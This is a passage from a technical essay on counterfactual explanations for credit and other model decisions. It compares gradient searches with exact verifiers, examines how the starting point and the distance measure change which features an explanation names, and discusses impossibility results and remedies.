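Under L∞, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, which is good for a method with no guarantee and much better than one-step attacks manage. But on the standard network, 52 of the 90 L∞ runs timed out, and these were not a random sample. The table's averages and those for all 90 runs imply that the attack's answers in the unfinished runs averaged about 0.078 from the image, nearly twice as far as in the finished ones. The true gap in the unfinished runs is unknown. Results on the adversarially trained network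 are somewhat reassuring, because the distances were much larger, nearly all the runs finished, and the average gap was the same. Only six runs finished under L1, too few to support a conclusion.

Many individual errors were much larger than the average, with the true minimum distance 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to local minima. When they moved the starting image a small step towards the proven nearest point, gradient search went on to find that point. Random steps helped little. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are many possible directions for a step, and few of them lead the search to the nearest point.

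If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it also tended to do badly on that image for others. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the proven minimum distances were 21% to 47% smaller than those the attack found. In the most extreme cases, the search had started in a direction away from the nearest point for most of the targets. An applicant with an inaccurate explanation therefore can't rely on a second question about the same refusal to expose the error.

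Marro and Lombardi repeated the comparison on a larger scale, using about 2,300 images from each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and networks of about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image, they ran six attacks plus random noise, kept the smallest valid change, and compared it with the result from MIPVerify, an exact integer-programming solver. Under L∞, the smallest change found was on average 4.1% larger than the true minimum for MNIST and 2.2% larger for CIFAR-10. These averages exclude the 12% and 16% of cases, respectively, in which the solver did not establish the minimum. Pooling attacks plausibly explains part of the improvement over the 2017 results, since one attack can succeed where another gets stuck, but the networks also differ and may account for some of it.

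Extra computation helped surprisingly little. The thorough settings and the exact solver together took about 45,000 processor-core hours on a cluster, while a lighter set of attack settings took about eight hours on one desktop machine and was about as accurate. The error was also so regular that a linear formula predicted the true distance from the attack's distance almost perfectly. Marro and Lombardi point out that someone checking robustness needs only the distance, so an attack that always overestimated it by 10% would do as well as an exact one. Someone who needs an explanation must also know which features the nearest point would have changed, and the formula cannot provide that.

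### The gap between one search and another

The exact nearest boundary point is unknown for most large networks, so researchers compare searches with each other. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with up to 2,000 passes through the model for each image. They scored each attack by how closely it matched the smallest change that any attack found for each image. A score of 100% would mean always matching the smallest known change.

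No attack achieved that on average, and the same attack could score very differently in different software. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in a popular library. The library restarted the search from five random points instead of one, which used up the allowance before the search could try smaller changes. On ImageNet under L2, the original code scored 36.2%, while another library's version, which had a different default prediction term, scored 95.9%. An attack's name is therefore not enough to predict its results, and the same is true of "Wachter's method". None of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size.

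*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by splitting a budget of passes among several complementary attacks. With 12,000 passes per image, the combinations scored at least 98% on each of 13 defended models not used to design them, under every distance tested. The average score rose steadily as the budget grew from 4,000 passes to 12,000. But the score is measured against the full collection of attacks, run for longer. Each attack gives only an upper limit on the true minimum distance, so the score stays high if all of them miss the same nearby point.

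This kind of search error can change what people conclude, as it did in a different task. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023) used a verifier to find the largest disagreement between pairs of networks, and discarded the networks that disagreed most with the rest. When repeated gradient searches replaced the verifier and everything else stayed the same, the searches often missed the largest disagreements. In most cases the procedure then kept networks that performed poorly on new inputs and that the verifier's version had discarded.

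### How large a model a solver can check

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues wrote that verifiers could soundly handle networks of only a few hundred units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest network entered in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. That size is a generous guide to what solvers can do, because it reflects problems that tools attempted, whether or not they solved them. Some of the VGG-16 problems also allow only one pixel to change. One competing team proposed a benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, that uses deliberately shallow and narrow models with about 70,000 parameters and allows each pixel value to change by at most 1/255.

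The competition's questions have yes-or-no answers, so a "no" shows only that the nearest boundary point is farther away than the distance tested. An attack that finds a boundary point gives an upper limit, but the gap between the two limits can be wide, and the true minimum could lie anywhere in it. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), the upper limits from a gradient attack on ten MNIST images were typically 1.5 to 5 times the lower limits from approximate proofs.

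The designers of one 2026 benchmark planted input changes that flip a network's decision but that standard gradient attacks struggle to find, to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe. Another 2026 benchmark rewrites a network into one that gives the same output for every input but is harder to verify, so the time an exact solver needs depends partly on how the network is written.

Rounding also limits verifiers. They mostly reason about exact numbers, while a deployed model rounds at every step. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the details of the software can change the class of a point extremely close to the boundary. The nearest boundary point is by definition such a point, so a bank that wants to give an applicant a usable figure has to add a small margin and run its own model on the result.

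These limits may be less severe for lending than they look. A network with 20 features and 50 hidden units has about 1,000 weights, a twentieth of the number in the 2017 MNIST network. Lenders should often be able to compute a proven minimum for a model of that size, and those that can but use gradient search alone are accepting an error they could have measured.

### A small error in distance, a different set of features

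An average error of 2% to 4% matters little for the distance, but it may matter for which features the explanation changes. Suppose the toy lender gave savings a weight of 2.9 instead of 2. Under L1 the smallest change would still be to raise income by 2 units, but raising savings by 2.07 units would also work. A search that returned the savings change would have an error of only 3.4%, yet its explanation would share no feature with the correct one.

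Straight-line length gives somewhat more protection when the boundary is flat, because a valid change that is 4% too long can then point at most 16 degrees away from the shortest one. Even so, adding 0.46 units of age, which the model ignores, to the lender's shortest change under L2 makes it only 4% longer, because lengths at right angles combine by squares. The explanation now changes age by more than it changes years in job, which rises by 0.43 units. On a curved boundary, the angle has no such limit. For example, if a one-feature model has boundaries at −1 and 1.04, an input at 0 has two answers in opposite directions whose lengths are within 4% of each other.

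Under L∞, which most of the proven comparisons use, distance is even less informative. The lender's smallest change raises all three features by 1 unit, and age can then move by up to 1 unit without increasing the distance, since only the largest change counts. The earlier argument that every feature in a smallest change must matter assumed that returning an irrelevant feature to its original value makes the change smaller, which is true under L1 and L2 but not under L∞. An attack could therefore match the proven L∞ distance exactly while altering many pixels that have no effect on the decision.

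Experiments on images confirm that the size of a change doesn't determine which features change. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, gave attacks a fixed L1 budget and then limited how much any single pixel value could change. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, limits of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success. The changes spread over nearly three times as many pixel values, by a measure that gives large changes more weight than small ones. The difference remained when they compared changes of about the same L1 size for the same image. Neither the limited nor the unlimited changes were proven to be the smallest possible, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the smallest changes vary.

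Restoring age to its original value would show that the age change was irrelevant. The same test would not catch the savings explanation, because savings do matter to the lender. Catching it requires checking whether there is a valid change, no larger than this one, that leaves savings alone. An exact solver can do this.

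## Dependence on the starting point

A lender can use either of two tests to check how easily its explanations change. A restart test keeps the applicant, the model and the objective fixed but starts the search from a different point. A shift test changes the applicant's data slightly and generates a new explanation. Papers on the robustness of explanations often use shift tests. *CONFEX* (2025), for example, measures "sensitivity" by picking a random point close to the input and computing a new explanation for it.

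Only a restart test, which varies the starting point while keeping the input fixed, isolates the effect of the search. Most searches start at the input, so shifting the input moves both the start and the point from which the program measures distance. The nearest boundary point may then change, and if it does, even a perfect solver would return a different answer.

### Four places to start

For some models, a tiny shift in the input makes the returned change up to 20 times smaller. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this with networks that predict violent crime in US communities from 99 features in the Communities and Crime dataset. The average change found by Wachter's method was 35.3 when the search started at the input, but 1.8 when they first added a fixed shift to the input. The shift totalled 0.8 standard deviations across all the features.

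Both averages cover communities without a Black majority and measure changes from the original, unshifted input. Valid changes with an average size of 1.8 were therefore available, but the search returned changes 20 times as large. We can identify this as search error without an exact solver. An auditor who ran the ordinary search on both groups would have found almost equal averages, 35.7 and 35.3, and no sign that much smaller changes were available to one group.

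Slack and colleagues then tried three other starting points: the average of the inputs that receive the favourable class, a random point within the range of the data, and the input plus random noise.

| Starting point | Average change | After the shift | Ratio | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 35.3 | 1.8 | 20 | 80.9% |
| Class mean | 42.3 | 2.5 | 17 | 81.4% |
| Random point | 15.7 | 3.8 | 4 | 80.2% |
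| Input plus noise | 10.3 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 75.3% |

Starting from a noisy copy of the input almost removed the effect of the shift, with some loss of accuracy. That loss may be avoidable, because with a variant of Wachter's method that favours changing few features, noise brought the ratio down to 1.04 and the model was 79.9% accurate. The accuracies differ from row to row, so each row evidently uses a different model, and the table doesn't show how the four starts compare on a single model. A ratio near 1 also means only that the two searches found changes of similar size, and both changes could still be much larger than necessary.

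In the class-mean row, both searches start at the same point and differ only in the origin from which they measure distance. The two origins are 0.65 standard deviations apart in total, yet one search ends 17 times farther from the input than the other. A fixed starting point therefore doesn't make a search stable, because a small change in the objective can change where it ends.

A noisy copy can also be far from the input. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each feature moves the starting point about 79 standard deviations when summed across 99 features, and the distance term then has to pull the search back. Starting from a noisy copy worked well for Wachter's method. For a method that also pulls the search towards typical examples of the target class, the average change was about 23 when the search started from the input, 72 from a noisy copy and 504 from a random point. These figures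 again come from different models, but they give little reason to think that one starting point suits every method.

### Ordinarily trained models

Most lenders don't use models like these. On networks that Slack and colleagues trained in the ordinary way, the same kind of shift changed the average size by 3% to 15% on Communities and Crime, depending on the method. On German credit records, it changed the average by less than 10% for three methods and by 32% for the one that uses typical examples.

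That is fairly reassuring, but averages can hide individual applicants whose answers changed a lot, and two changes of the same size can involve different features. The ordinary networks were also trained for only 50 steps, so their scores may have been smoother than those of a fully trained model.

Restart tests on ordinary models are harder to find. The MNIST experiment by Carlini and colleagues comes close, since moving the starting point a small step was enough for gradient search to find the proven nearest point. In experiments by Slack and colleagues, the ADAM optimiser sometimes never left the starting point, so they had to switch to another optimiser, which did find valid changes. An applicant's explanation could therefore depend on the combination of starting point and optimiser.

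A search that doesn't use gradients also provides indirect evidence. Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, explained ordinary random forests and neural networks with a genetic algorithm, which starts from a random population of candidates and repeatedly mixes and mutates the best ones. They ran it five times for each person and kept the best result. In rare cases, the algorithm returned a smaller change when they added a requirement to the objective. Adding a requirement can't make the smallest possible change any smaller, so the original search must have missed the minimum in all five runs.

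A recent method for images seems to depend much less on its starting point, though the start still has some effect on the result. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports a restart test with 15 runs per image, each beginning from a different picture of the target class. When the task was to turn cats into dogs, the final images varied about a quarter as much as the starting pictures. The figure was similar for turning unsmiling faces into smiling ones.

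### An exact solver can jump too

Suppose a model approves anyone whose value of some feature x is at least 1 or at most −1. An applicant at 0 has two nearest changes, up by 1 and down by 1. An applicant at 0.01 has only one, up by 0.99, and an applicant at −0.01 has only one, down by 0.99. These last two applicants are 0.02 apart, but an exact solver moves them to points that are 2 apart. Both answers are correct, so a better search would not bring them closer together.

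Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, give a version with two features, in which the model rejects every applicant inside a circle. Two applicants on opposite sides of the centre have nearest points on opposite sides of the circle, however close to the centre they are. Their explanations can therefore be any number of times further apart than the applicants themselves. For an applicant exactly at the centre, every point on the circle is equally near.

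The size of the smallest change is much less sensitive to the starting point. If two refused applicants are a distance t apart, their smallest changes differ in size by at most t, because each applicant could reach the other's nearest point by moving at most t farther than the other does. The applicants at 0.01 and −0.01 both need a change of 0.99.

Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, therefore propose judging stability by the sizes of the changes rather than by where they lead. They argue that the shape of the boundary can cause large jumps in location, so it is unreasonable to blame only the explainer. This is a reasonable way to judge the solver, but it won't help two near-identical applicants who receive opposite advice. Their remedy for an unstable input also seems doubtful, because it finds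 a stable point nearby and explains that instead, so the applicant receives an explanation for an input that isn't theirs.

### An impossibility theorem

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, a method cannot avoid these jumps even if it gives up on the nearest point and returns some other useful change. The theorem covers every method that returns a single list of numbers, one for each feature. This includes minimal-change explanations, which list how much each feature should change, and the feature scores from LIME and SHAP.

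The theorem concerns two requirements, recourse sensitivity and continuity. Recourse sensitivity means that if an applicant can get the outcome they want with a change of length at most δ, the explanation must point in the direction of some such change. It needn't be the smallest change, and the explanation may get the length wrong. Continuity means that the explanation never jumps as the input changes smoothly.

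Fokkema and colleagues proved that for every δ greater than 0 there is a continuous model for which no method meets both requirements. They assume that:

- whether applicants are satisfied depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change;
- some pair of outputs would satisfy an applicant who moved from one to the other, but not one who stayed at the first;
- the possible inputs include a straight line longer than δ, along which applicants are free to move.

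They measure length as straight-line distance and expect the result to extend to many other distances. The theorem holds whether applicants can change anything, can change only a limited number of features, or can move only in certain directions.

The model that approves values of at least 1 or at most −1 shows how the proof works. Let δ be 1.5. An applicant at 0.7 can reach 1 but not −1, so their explanation must be positive. An applicant at −0.7 can reach −1 but not 1, so theirs must be negative. If the explanation changes continuously between these two applicants, it must be zero somewhere between them. But every applicant in that range can get approved by moving in at least one direction, so an explanation of zero, which gives no direction, breaks the first requirement.

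With δ = 0.5, this model would not produce a contradiction. Applicants between −0.5 and 0.5 couldn't reach approval, so the method's output could pass through zero there. The theorem still holds for δ = 0.5 because one can choose another model with a narrower refused region.

Some models don't have this problem. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the nearest point under straight-line distance is unique and moves continuously as the applicant's features change, so an exact solver meets both requirements. The toy lender's approved region is convex, so its L2 explanations never jump. But adding a single squared feature to a linear model can be enough to cause the problem, and Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most non-trivial models used in practice. The theorem doesn't apply if every feature is a yes-or-no answer, because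 the set of possible inputs then contains no straight line.

The theorem also doesn't give the number of people affected. Exact ties are rare, since the inputs with more than one nearest point have zero volume in the setting Fokkema and colleagues study. But they warn against dismissing ties, because everyone close to one has a near neighbour with a very different explanation. In the one-feature model above, only the applicant at exactly 0 has a tie, but if refused applicants are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a shift of up to 0.1 can reverse the advice for a tenth of them.

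Explanations are more stable for applicants close to the boundary, since someone at 0.9 would have to move by 0.9 before the other side became equally near. This may explain a result in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025). Across ten datasets, explanations changed less for inputs where the model had more aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from overlapping classes rather than a shortage of data. Such inputs plausibly tend to lie near the boundary.

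### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy for a bad start is to run the search from many random starts and keep the nearest valid result, as Wachter and colleagues did. If each run has a probability p of finding the nearest point, then n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.05, it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of finding it. Since p is usually unknown, it is hard to tell how many runs are enough.

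The number of restarts needed can become enormous as features are added. In the ReLU model with one feature from the last section, about 31% of noisy copies lead the search to the nearest point. If a copy had to succeed independently in each of ten such features, the probability would be about 1 in 130,000. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) makes a similar point about storing earlier answers and returning the closest, which may be mostly futile when many features create many local minima. Restarts also don't resolve ties, and may make matters worse by letting chance decide which of two tied changes an applicant hears about.

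Returning several answers helps with ties. Leofante and Potyka prove this for a program that returns every valid change at most ε larger than the smallest. If two refused applicants are less than ε/2 apart, the first applicant's list is guaranteed to include the second applicant's nearest accepted point. If the distance between the applicants is t, that point is at most t farther from the first applicant than from the second, and the sizes of their smallest changes differ by at most t. The point's distance from the first applicant therefore exceeds that applicant's minimum by at most 2t, which is less than ε.

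Changes at the edge of the list can still drop out after a tiny shift, but by then they are ε worse than the best one. The length of the list is a greater problem, because it is infinite for features like income and can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no features.

Leofante and Potyka therefore approximate the list. Their program takes training examples that the model puts in the other class, keeps the closest ones, and discards any that lie in nearly the same direction as one already chosen. It then moves each example towards the applicant by repeated halving until it is just past the boundary. They compared the program with DiCE on small, ordinarily trained networks, shifting each input slightly and allowing at most five answers. Under L1, the worst mismatch between the answers before and after the shift was 23% to 30% smaller than DiCE's on the three datasets in their main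 comparison. The program took 0.3 seconds or less per input, while DiCE took more than a minute.

The instability was still considerable. On diabetes data, the worst mismatch averaged 0.51, while the answers averaged 1.13 in size. A poor starting point can't be the reason, because this program doesn't follow gradients or start at random.

The program also does not guarantee that any answer it returns is the nearest. Suppose the toy lender's closest approved example has 1 more unit of income than the applicant, 2 more of savings and 1 more year in the job. These differences add 8 points to the score, and the applicant needs only 6, so the program stops three quarters of the way to the example, with a change of L1 size 3. Raising income alone would have required a change of only 2.

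A program that returns several explanations also needs a rule for which differences between them matter. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) review many such rules in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* and find that some conflict. Two programs that use different rules can therefore return different sets of explanations even if neither search fails.

Robust search, the third remedy, deals with a different kind of instability. Virgolin and Fracaros consider setbacks that occur after a person receives an explanation. In their example, a heart patient could treat a vitamin deficiency at a cost of 3 or high blood pressure at a cost of 4. If setbacks could add 2.5 to the first cost and 1 to the second, treating high blood pressure becomes the better choice, with a total of 5 rather than 5.5. For features that should stay the same, their program tests 64 random disturbances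 around each candidate and penalises candidates that often lose the desired class.

Protecting explanations against disturbances meant that the changes took 1 to 7 times as much effort when no disturbance occurred. When disturbances did occur, explanations generated without accounting for them typically required 5 to 10 times the effort originally estimated, and over 100 times in some cases on income data. The robust explanations could also require changes to more features, up to about three more on one dataset. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other robust methods that guard against retraining of the model or return a whole region of valid changes instead of a single point.

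A robust search can be the right choice for someone who plans to act on the advice, but it no longer looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and it doesn't remove ties. If the search required a safety margin of 0.2 for the model that approves values of at least 1 or at most −1, the applicant at 0 would still be equally far from the two nearest options, 1.2 and −1.2.

### Telling an artefact from a true jump

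The size of the smallest valid change cannot differ between two starting points by more than the distance between them, so a lender can check for search error by running one more search from a nearby point. Suppose an applicant receives a change of size 2.5, and a copy of the applicant shifted by 0.1 receives a valid change of size 2.0. The applicant could reach the copy's end point with a change of at most 2.1, so the first search has a search error of at least 0.4. The lender can correct part of this error by offering the applicant the copy's end point. Both searches must use the same model and distance, and neither may include other penalties. In a restart test the shift is zero, so any difference in size is search error.

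An applicant can unintentionally run a version of this test by completing half of the recommended change and asking for a new explanation. If the original end point was the nearest, it is still a nearest point from halfway there, at half the original distance, because any closer end point would also have been closer to the applicant at the start. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* describes a gradient search that breaks this rule. After the person completes half of one recommendation, the search sends them towards a different end point, and completing half of that recommendation returns them to where they began. They could repeat this cycle forever without being approved, and the search is at fault because the boundary never moved.

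If the end point jumps but the sizes of the two changes differ by no more than the shift in starting point, the test does not reveal a fault in the search. If both end points are also proven to be the nearest ones, the jump comes from the boundary itself, and the applicant has two very different options that require changes of almost the same size. The applicant at 0.01 can be approved by going up 0.99 or down 1.01, and hearing both options would make the neighbour's opposite advice much easier to understand.

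## How the measure of change decides which features are named

Even an exact solver, which makes no search errors, can explain one refusal in several ways, because someone has to tell it what "smallest" means. The toy lender's applicant is 6 points short of approval, and each unit of income, savings and years in job adds 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. Five measures of change give these smallest changes:

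| Measure of change | Income | Savings | Years in job | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, straight-line length | +1.29 | +0.86 | +0.43 | 1.60 |
| L1, sum of the changes | +2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| L∞, largest single change | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| L1, with savings twice as spread out | 0 | +3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Number of features changed | +2 alone, or | +3 alone, or | +6 alone | 1 |

The fourth row applies the MAD-weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues to a second lender, which uses the same model but whose applicants' savings vary twice as much. In the first lender's units, its MADs are 1, 2 and 1, so a unit of savings counts for half as much. Every change in the table brings the score to exactly 0, and each is provably the smallest by its own measure. The boundary is the same in every row, so the changes differ only because the distance is measured differently.

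All the points at a given distance from the applicant form a surface. If that distance grows until the surface touches the boundary, which is a plane, the first point of contact is the explanation. Under L2 the surface is a sphere, and the line from its centre to the point of contact meets the plane at a right angle, so the change follows the gradient (3, 2, 1). Under L1 the surface is an octahedron, two pyramids joined at the base, with corners on the feature axes. A plane normally touches it first at a corner, where only one feature has changed. Under L∞ the surface is a cube, and the plane normally touches that first at a corner too, but there every feature has changed by the same amount.

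Doubling the spread of savings doubles the octahedron's length along the savings axis, so its savings corner reaches the plane before its income corner does. If the measure is the number of features changed, the points one change away form three lines through the applicant, one for each feature. All three lines cross the plane, so the three features tie. A larger rise in the same feature still counts as one change, so this measure also doesn't determine how far the feature has to move.

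L1, L2 and L∞ belong to the family of distances (Σ|δₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where δₖ is the change in feature k. When p is greater than 1, the smallest change that reaches a flat boundary changes each feature in proportion to wₖ^(1/(p−1)), where wₖ is the feature's (positive) weight. At p = 2 the changes are in the ratio 3:2:1. At p = 1.5 the ratio is 9:4:1, which gives rises of 1.50, 0.67 and 0.17. As p falls towards 1, the change concentrates on income, and as p grows, the three changes approach equality. A reader who knows the measure can work out the relative weights of all three features from the L2 answer. The L1 answer shows only that income has the largest weight, and the L∞ answer shows only the direction in which each feature counts.

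The units matter as much as p. Under the MAD-weighted L1 distance, the solver picks the feature with the largest product of weight and MAD, so it switches from income to savings as soon as the MAD of savings exceeds 1.5. A lender that recalculates its MADs every year could cross that threshold without changing its model, and every refused applicant's explanation would then name savings instead of income. The shift is more gradual under L2, where doubling the spread of savings makes the smallest change 0.69 units of income, 1.85 of savings and 0.23 of years in job.

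### An exact solver on census records

The same effect appears with a real dataset and a less convenient model. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) translated models and distances into logical formulas and used an exact solver to find the smallest change to within 0.00001. They divided each numerical change by the feature's range in the data and counted any change of category as 1, so changing someone's occupation counts as much as moving their age across its whole range.

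One of their models was a random forest trained on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For 500 people with the unfavourable prediction, they checked how often the smallest change altered age, and how much larger it became when they prohibited changes to age:

| Measure of change | Explanations that change age | Average increase in size without age |
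|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| L1 | 20.4% | 100.3% |
| L∞ | 84.4% | 32.8% |

An auditor who measured change by the number of features changed would find age in about one explanation in eight, while one who used L∞ would find it in about five in six. Search error can't explain the gap, because the solver's error is negligible.

Ties and unnecessary changes do affect these figures. When Karimi and colleagues measured change by the number of features altered, 66 explanations altered age. After they prohibited changes to age, 27 of the 66 people received an equally small explanation that altered only occupation or only capital gains, so for them age had been one of several tied options. Under L∞, a feature can move without increasing the measured change as long as another moves further, so some of the 84.4% may be unnecessary changes. But prohibiting changes to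 age made the smallest change a third larger on average, so age must often have mattered.

Karimi and colleagues take the frequent changes to age as a sign that the forest depends strongly, and possibly unfairly, on age. The L1 figure supports this for the people whose smallest L1 change includes age, since every feature in such a change matters to the decision. Age may still have mattered for the other 79.6%.

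They also tried the simplest search, which returns the nearest person in the dataset with the other prediction. When they measured change by the number of features changed, the share of explanations that altered age rose from 13.2% to 78.8%, because real people usually differ in many ways at once. This is a large search error for someone who wants the smallest change, but the correct answer for someone who asks which real person with the other prediction is most similar.

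### Ten programs and forty datasets

Published programs tend to differ in both their measure and their search. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) compared ten of them, along with SHAP and Anchors, which returns an if–then rule meant to be enough for the decision, in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*. They trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets and explained 200 decisions per model with each of the twelve methods, for a total of 192,000 explanations.

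In one example from the Adult dataset, the model predicted that a 26-year-old widowed Native American woman earned less than $50,000. Two programs changed only her capital gains, to $8,614. DiCE raised her age to 50 and her capital gains to $28,533. A fourth program made her married, Black, 17 years old and from Hong Kong, and a fifth made her a 39-year-old man with a master's degree whose family role was "wife". A bank whose model relied on sex or race could conceal this by picking an explanation that leaves both unchanged.

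Brughmans and colleagues measured how far the ten programs make this possible. Feature exclusion, the share of features that at least one explanation leaves unchanged, averaged 99.6% for both types of model. The figure is high partly because short explanations leave out most features automatically, and because features that the model ignores also count as exclusions. The program with the shortest explanations changed 15.7% of the features for random forests, so feature exclusion would have been 84.3% with that program alone. Adding the other programs brings it close to 100%, so hardly any feature appears in every explanation.

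Getting a chosen feature into an explanation was harder. Feature span, the share of features that at least one explanation changes, averaged 62.1% for random forests and 63.3% for neural networks, and ranged from about 20% to 100% between datasets. For random forests, GeCo, one of the ten programs, changed 74% of the features on average, more than the 62.1% for all ten together. The two averages must therefore cover different decisions, probably because GeCo sometimes found no explanation.

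Comparing pairs of programs gives some idea of whether the measure or the search is responsible. Four of the ten programs are versions of NICE, which finds the nearest person in the training data with the other prediction. Three of these versions then copy only some of that person's values, using different criteria to choose them. The last column shows what share of the features changed by either explanation are changed by only one of them.

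| Pair, for random forests | Main difference | Features not shared |
|---|---|---|
| NICE for small changes, NICE for few changes | criterion | 18.8% |
| NICE for small changes, NICE for realistic changes | criterion | 40.4% |
| NICE for few changes, SEDC (also for few changes) | search | 67.4% |
| NICE for small changes, DiCE (also for small changes) | search | 74.7% |

The search appears to matter much more than the criterion, but the comparison probably understates the criterion's effect because the NICE versions all copy from the same person, which limits how much their explanations can differ. The programs in the last two pairs differ in how they scale features or which replacement values they consider, as well as in their search. Brughmans and colleagues list DiCE as a gradient method but ran it with random sampling, which leaves only one gradient search among the ten. The study also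 used no exact solver, so it can't establish which explanations were the smallest by their own measure. Separating the effect of the search from that of the measure would require running several searches under each of several measures.

Brughmans and colleagues argue that the disagreement doesn't make any of the explanations wrong, because every one of them changes the prediction. That makes them all valid, but a valid explanation isn't necessarily the nearest one. SEDC and the sparsity version of NICE are both designed to alter as few features as possible, yet for random forests SEDC altered 38.3% of features on average and NICE 15.7%. Unless SEDC searched a narrower range of changes or the averages cover different people, it must often have missed an explanation that altered fewer features.

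### Is any scale neutral?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider this freedom a reason not to rely on such explanations when the two sides have opposing interests, as a bank and a refused applicant do. The bank can choose whichever method suits it, and the applicant can't detect the choice. A regulator could prescribe one distance, but would then have to justify it.

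Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that training data cannot justify a measure of change. Any distance across several features needs an exchange rate between them, such as how many dollars of income equal a year of employment. The usual formulas base this rate on how widely each feature varies among the lender's customers. In their example, a year in the job is equivalent to $5,000 of income under one lender's data and $10,000 under a competitor's. Suppose both lenders have the same decision boundary and would approve the same applicant with either $7,000 more income or one more year in the job. The first lender would treat $7,000 as 1.4 years and recommend waiting a year, while the second would treat it as 0.7 years and recommend earning more.

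Barocas and colleagues suggest that the most sensible outside standard would be the money, effort or time each change really takes. But this varies from person to person, and a lender can learn it only by collecting much more information about people's lives. Features also don't change independently. If the toy lender's applicant took a better-paid job that raised income by 2 units but lowered years in job by 1 unit, the score would reach only −1, and the lender would still refuse.

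How hard a feature is to change is also the wrong standard for someone contesting a decision, because a search for easy changes would avoid race. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Official guidance lets a lender identify them by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, which doesn't involve the nearest boundary point. Suppose the toy lender's applicant trails that group by 1.5 points on income, 1.5 on savings and 3 on years in job. The lender would give years in job as the main reason, although the smallest change under L1 is to raise income.

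A defender of minimal-change explanations can reply that stating the distance measure makes the claim exact, even if its units are unfair. "No change totalling less than 2 units would have led to approval" is then either true or false, and an exact solver can prove which. The lender should publish the measure before making any decisions, so that it can't choose a convenient one for each applicant. This reply seems right about nearness, but it doesn't support the step from "raising income is the smallest change" to "income was the main reason", because only the first claim depends openly on how much change in one feature counts as equal to a change in another.

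One can also avoid exchange rates by reporting how far each feature would have to move on its own to change the decision. For the toy lender, that is 2 units of income, 3 of savings or 6 of years in job, whichever distance in the table is used. But changing one feature may not be enough, as Mothilal and Tan often found on German credit records. One would then also have to report combined changes to several features, and there can be infinitely many of these.

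### Distances with a justification

Some recent proposals try to derive the distance from a principle. In *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024) object that the usual method treats the changed input as the original plus an arbitrary displacement, which can produce combinations of features that almost no real person has. They instead treat the original and the changed input as a pair drawn together from the data, with a setting α that controls how closely the two are related, from independent at α = 0 to identical at α = 1.

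If the data follow a normal distribution, this moves the point of smallest distance from the applicant's own position to a point a fraction 1 − α of the way towards the average person. Changes also count as smaller when features move together as they usually do. Suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.5 among the toy lender's applicants. With α close to 1, the smallest change then raises income by 1.20 units, savings by 1.05 and years in job by 0.30. It relies more on savings than the L2 answer does, because people with higher incomes tend to have more savings.

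Under L1 and L2, a feature in a proven smallest change must matter to the model, but that guarantee disappears once the distance takes account of correlations. Suppose that age, which the model ignores, has a correlation of 0.5 with income, and that the other features are uncorrelated. The smallest change under this distance makes the applicant 0.64 units older as well as richer. Restoring the original age would leave the decision the same but increase the distance from 1.60 to 1.77, because an income that high is less typical at the original age.

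Another approach is to use several measures instead of choosing one. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a procedure that collects explanations from several programs and discards any explanation if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. For the toy lender, with L1, L2 and L∞ as the measures, raising income alone has size 2 on all three, so the procedure would discard raising savings alone (size 3) and raising years in job alone (size 6). It would keep the other changes. If the second lender's MAD-weighted distance were added, the procedure would also keep raising savings alone, which is the best option on that measure. If too many explanations remain, the procedure selects the one closest to an ideal that has the best value on every measure, which again requires a way to compare one measure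 with another.

### The smallest region of an image

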